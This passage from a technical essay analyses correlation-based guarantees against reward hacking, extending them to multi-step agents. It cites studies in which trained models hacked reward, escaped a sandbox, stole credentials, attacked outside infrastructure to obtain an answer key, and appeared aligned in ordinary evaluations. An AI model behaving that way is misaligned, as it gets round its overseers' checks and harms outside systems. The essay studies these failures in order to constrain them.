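The true reward is harder to deal with, because capping it would only hide what the designers care about. If the exploit has a proxy reward of 3 but a true reward of −1,000, at a probability of 1 in 10,000, the correlation falls to about 0.07. A designer who knew this would rightly apply nearly the largest possible penalty. But the correct value of $r$ would be no easier to measure, because a sample of 1,000 responses would again usually show a perfect correlation.

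### Agents that work over many steps

Laidlaw et al. and Liu et al. tested language models only on single responses. Many current systems use tools to work through long tasks, where occupancy is harder to measure.

One way to apply the theory is to treat a complete transcript, including the tools' outputs, as a single action. The tools respond to a given command with the same probabilities under both policies, so those probabilities cancel, and the density ratio is the product of the ratios for the model's own tokens. This approach needs no discriminator, and rewards can depend on the whole history. But with the same divergence per token as in the earlier example of a 1,000-token response, a transcript of 100,000 tokens has a divergence of about $10^{432}$, and no realistic proxy gain could outweigh the penalty.

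Much of this divergence could come from irrelevant differences in wording. The designer could instead compare short summaries of each transcript, recording, for example, which files the agent changed and which computers it contacted. The guarantee still holds if both rewards depend only on what the summary contains, for the same reason that it holds for state occupancy when rewards ignore the action. An exploit that the summary leaves out would not affect the measured divergence.

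An agent's exploits can be far from its starting behaviour. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, a 2026 study at Anthropic, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. The checkpoint it was trained from never made an unauthorised attack in these tests.

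By that measure the checkpoint is a good baseline, and a chi-squared penalty would strongly discourage the attacks. But it would discourage legitimate techniques just as strongly if they were equally rare at the start. Developers use reinforcement learning on this scale partly to teach models to do things they could rarely do before, and a penalty strong enough to exclude new exploits would prevent much of that learning. Proceeding in rounds could allow more of it, but would require new judgments each time.

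Those judgments would have to cover the right tasks. Qi and colleagues found that their model appeared aligned in evaluations that had neither a clear grader nor a misaligned way to earn a high reward. A designer who re-estimated the correlation on ordinary conversations would probably have found nothing wrong.

The guarantees also compare two policies in the same environment, while a deployed agent meets tasks it was not trained on. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment* reports that two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, learned to hack exploitable coding tasks and then also hacked held-out tasks with a different structure. The models showed essentially no undesired behavior in tests of character, or where there was no reward to guess at. A guarantee for the training tasks would therefore have to be recalculated for any new set of tasks, using a correlation and density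 ratios measured on those tasks.
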